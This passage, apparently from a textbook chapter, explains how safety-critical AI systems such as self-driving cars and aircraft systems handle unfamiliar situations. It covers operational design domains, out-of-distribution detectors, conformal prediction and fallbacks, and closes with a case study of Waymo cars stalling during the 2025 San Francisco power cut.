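Separate limits on each variable aren't enough, because the variables interact. Suppose a self-driving car can see 100 metres ahead. By the earlier formula, it can stop within that distance from 37 metres per second on a dry road (friction coefficient 0.7), but only from 24 metres per second on a wet road (0.3). A domain that allowed speeds up to 35 metres per second and friction down to 0.3 would permit both extremes at once, and the car would then need over 200 metres to stop. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, say that such relations are often almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather.

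Once a developer has stated a domain, she can replace "the car handles every scenario" with a claim that evidence can support or refute, such as "on these streets, below this speed and without snow, the car injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do". She still has to deal with trips that leave the domain. Suppose 99% of trips stay inside it, and one in 100,000 of those ends in a crash. On the remaining 1%, a monitor recognises the problem nine times out of ten and the car stops safely. When the monitor misses the problem, the car keeps driving, and one in 100 of these trips ends in a crash. The missed trips are only 0.1% of the total, but they cause about as many crashes as all the trips inside the domain.

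Except in simple cases such as the aircraft encounters, a stated domain also doesn't list everything that can happen within it. A vehicle can be driving through a tunnel on a dry day at a permitted speed, all within its domain, when a horse walks in.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as its maker intended and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. The examples below are for an imagined self-driving car in 2015.

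| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked car, which it steers around | Low sun, which hides pedestrians from its camera |
| Unknown | A shared electric scooter left on the pavement | A scooter rider whose speed it misjudges |

Engineers reduce the known hazards by improving the design, such as by adding radar, or by narrowing the conditions of use, such as by keeping the car off some roads at sunset. They look for unknown hazards with simulations, expert analysis and long test drives, and can then work on the ones they find. The standard doesn't require them to find every hazard, but they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and continue to watch for problems after the vehicle goes on sale.

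An argument about unknown hazards has to use something like the Good–Turing estimate or the rule of three, which assume that conditions don't change. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system. A scenario that is harmless for a car with radar may be hazardous for one without it, so an engineer who changes the sensors has to classify the scenarios again.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from confidence

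A system can't switch to a safer response unless something detects that a case is unfamiliar. The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed one in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cows, camels and horses. For each photograph, it calculates a raw score for each animal, raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Scores of 4 for cow, 1 for camel and 0 for horse give cow a probability of 94%. The developer runs the network on held-out photographs of the three animals and picks a threshold that the highest probability exceeds in 95% of them, say 70%. If a photograph of a tractor produces scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest probability is 51%, which is below the threshold,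 so the detector flags it.

But the three probabilities must add up to 100% even when the photograph shows none of the animals. Another tractor might get scores of 8, 2 and 0, and so a 99.7% probability of being a cow. Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far enough from the data in almost any direction. This happens because the network's scores follow straight lines beyond the data, so the gaps between them keep growing. Real photographs can't move infinitely far away, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but confident mistakes on strange images are still common.

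### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from distance

Other detectors ignore confidence and measure how close a new case is to known ones. Christensen, Köster and colleagues use such a measure to work out an operational design domain from recorded data. The closeness of a new case to one recorded case is

closeness = exp(−½ × (distance ÷ width)²),

where the width controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. To combine the results, the program subtracts each closeness from 1, multiplies the answers together, and subtracts the product from 1.

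Suppose an aircraft system has records at air temperatures of 10 and 14 °C, each with a width of 2 degrees, and the threshold for belonging to the domain is 0.5. A flight at 12 °C has a closeness of 0.61 to each record and a combined score of 0.85, so it is inside the domain. A flight at 20 °C scores 0.01 and is outside. If engineers know that the system doesn't work at 17 °C, which scores 0.33, the program narrows the nearest record's width until that score is low enough. Halving the square of the width twice lowers the score at 17 °C to 0.01, while 12 °C scores 0.66 and stays inside.

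The method counts records of the same conditions only once, so it describes which conditions the data cover but not how often each arises. A domain drawn around the data also makes the data complete almost by definition, so EASA's requirement would be very easy to meet if a developer could declare that her system is meant to work wherever she has records. It is more useful to compare the derived domain with the conditions that customers need, because the difference shows where she has to collect more data or restrict the system's use. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems and one aviation case, so it is unclear how well it would work with many more variables.

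For photographs, detectors usually compare the network's internal summaries of the images instead of the pixels. This works only if the summaries record the relevant differences. If a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass, its summary of a tractor in a meadow may be very close to its summary of a cow.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared many detectors on networks trained on ImageNet. It scored each detector by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. On unfamiliar images that were similar to familiar categories, the confidence method scored about 76% and a method based on distance to the nearest training images scored about 71%. On very different images, the confidence method scored about 85% and the distance method about 90%. Both methods did worse on the similar images, which may also be more dangerous in use because a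 person supervising the system could easily miss them too.

### When detection cannot be learned

Better detectors will help, but there is a mathematical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (not the Fang team that studied CLIP) examined when a detector trained on enough familiar cases, and no unfamiliar ones, could get close to the best possible performance, whatever the unfamiliar cases turned out to be.

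They show that this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Suppose a car has learned to drive in a city where fog hides the road in 10% of camera images. Fog hides the road in 40% of images from a mountain pass the car has never seen, and the foggy images from the two places look identical. A detector that accepts foggy images as familiar misses 40% of the mountain images, and one that rejects them raises a false alarm on 10% of the city images. Rejecting them produces fewer errors only if more than a fifth of all images come from the mountain. The developer can't work out the mountain's share from city images, however many she collects.

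Fang, Li and colleagues also proved that detection can't be learned if nothing restricts what unfamiliar cases may look like. Learning it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, for instance if the range of inputs is unlimited and the family of models isn't flexible enough. They found that detection can be learned if the two don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the models are flexible enough to draw any boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

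Despite these theorems, a detector that catches most of the unfamiliar images a car actually encounters may prevent many crashes, even if it falls far short of the theoretical best in some imaginable worlds. But a developer who claims that her detector will catch anything new is assuming something about what new things look like, and a benchmark tests that assumption only on the images chosen for it.

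### Conformal prediction

A system can also show its uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single answer. *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, turns almost any model's predictions into ranges with a guarantee.

Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The hospital takes 99 patients who were not in the training data and calculates the difference between each one's predicted and actual stay. It finds the 95th smallest difference, say 3 days. If the model then predicts 5 days for a new patient, the hospital gives a range of 3 days either side, or 2 to 8 days. Such ranges contain the actual stay at least 95% of the time.

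The proof assumes that the patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are always exchangeable. When the new patient's error is ranked with the other 99, it is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the actual stay whenever the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old ones, which is true for ranks 1 to 95. With no ties, the probability is exactly 95%, and ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, although the ranges will then be wide.

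The 95% is an average over patients and over possible sets of 99. With a particular set, the ranges may be right a few percentage points more or less often than that. Accuracy can vary much more between groups of patients. If 95% of the hospital's patients are adults, the ranges could be right for 98% of adults and only 38% of children and still average 95%.

Suppose a clinic where 90% of patients are children uses the same ranges. The ranges will be right for 44% of its patients, even if each kind of patient is as predictable as before. The guarantee doesn't apply because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the 99. The clinic could restore it by recalculating the errors on its own patients. Statisticians have also adapted reweighting to these ranges for cases where the mix of patients changes in a known way.

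Christensen and colleagues use conformal prediction to set their detector's threshold. With 99 held-out familiar cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest closeness score. A new familiar case then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it and being wrongly rejected. The method does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar cases the detector will catch.

### What the system does next

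A model can respond to an unfamiliar case by *abstaining*, or declining to answer. Suppose a model misreads 5% of X-rays overall, but 30% of the tenth with the lowest confidence scores. If doctors read that tenth instead, the model's error rate on the rest falls to about 2.2%. Abstaining doesn't prevent mistakes made with high confidence, because the model still answers those cases.

When someone must act immediately, engineers can provide a simpler backup. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice in a table calculated beforehand. The table is too large to store easily on current aircraft hardware, so engineers have tried replacing it with neural networks, but these don't reproduce it exactly. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that uses less memory than the table without changing the advice. This is possible because the table has a finite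 number of entries, so engineers can check the network on every one. The check ensures that the new system matches the table, but the table itself could contain bad advice.

Stopping is a common backup for a car, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. The machine can also hand over to a person, if one is available and has enough time. If an inattentive driver takes ten seconds to understand the situation, a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. In the earlier evidence on overrides, hotline staff often caught faulty scores, but most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they overruled. EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions.

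Under EASA's 2024 guidance, a system should monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain and its outputs within the expected limits of performance, and report departures to its users. Monitoring outputs can catch some problems even when the input looks normal. For example, a landing system might receive a clear image and still place the runway 50 metres from where it was in the last frame. Reporting is useful only if someone can respond to all the reports.

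### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The Associated Press and other news organisations reported that Waymo's driverless cars had stopped in the streets, some at crossings with their hazard lights flashing, while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. Reuters reported that the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, was looking into the incident.

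In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that it had designed its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its decision. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

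The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could deal with dark signals. They don't show how often the fallback failed, because the company's account left out how many cars stopped and for how long. The company also had an interest in presenting the problem as one of staffing and caution rather than driving, although the news reports of stationary cars fit its explanation.

A fallback that works well every day can fail when many cars need it at once. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each asks for help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. Ten members of staff, who each take a minute per request, can answer 600 an hour. In a power cut, each car asks once an hour, so 1,000 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 400 every hour. After an hour, a car that asks for help has to wait 40 minutes. The delay comes from the number of requests, since no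 car has met anything unfamiliar and the staff are working as fast as before.

Whether the power cut counts as a new scenario depends on whether the system is a single car or the whole service, including the fleet and its staff. A dark signal was already a known case for a single car, so a thousand more examples in the training data would have added little. But the confirmation procedure was not suited to hundreds of simultaneous requests from the fleet. A detector in each car would not have detected anything unusual, because only the length of the queue was unusual, and no camera records that. It therefore makes sense to count the power cut as a new scenario for the service, and to include the number of cars needing help at the same time in the service's operational domain.

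A fleet's mileage is also weaker evidence about such events than it looks, because the experiences of cars in the same event are not independent. A thousand cars in one power cut are closer to one case than to a thousand. Waymo's cars may have passed many dark signals before that Saturday, but the company had far fewer city-wide power cuts to learn from.

Engineers could have found the problem beforehand by simulating the queue for staff when every car asks for help more often. They would still have to think of the other things the cars share, such as the mobile network. An earthquake could cut the power, block roads and bring down that network together, leaving cars that face unfamiliar streets unable to reach staff. Letting cars proceed without confirmation shortens the queue, but it also removes a check when a car is wrong.
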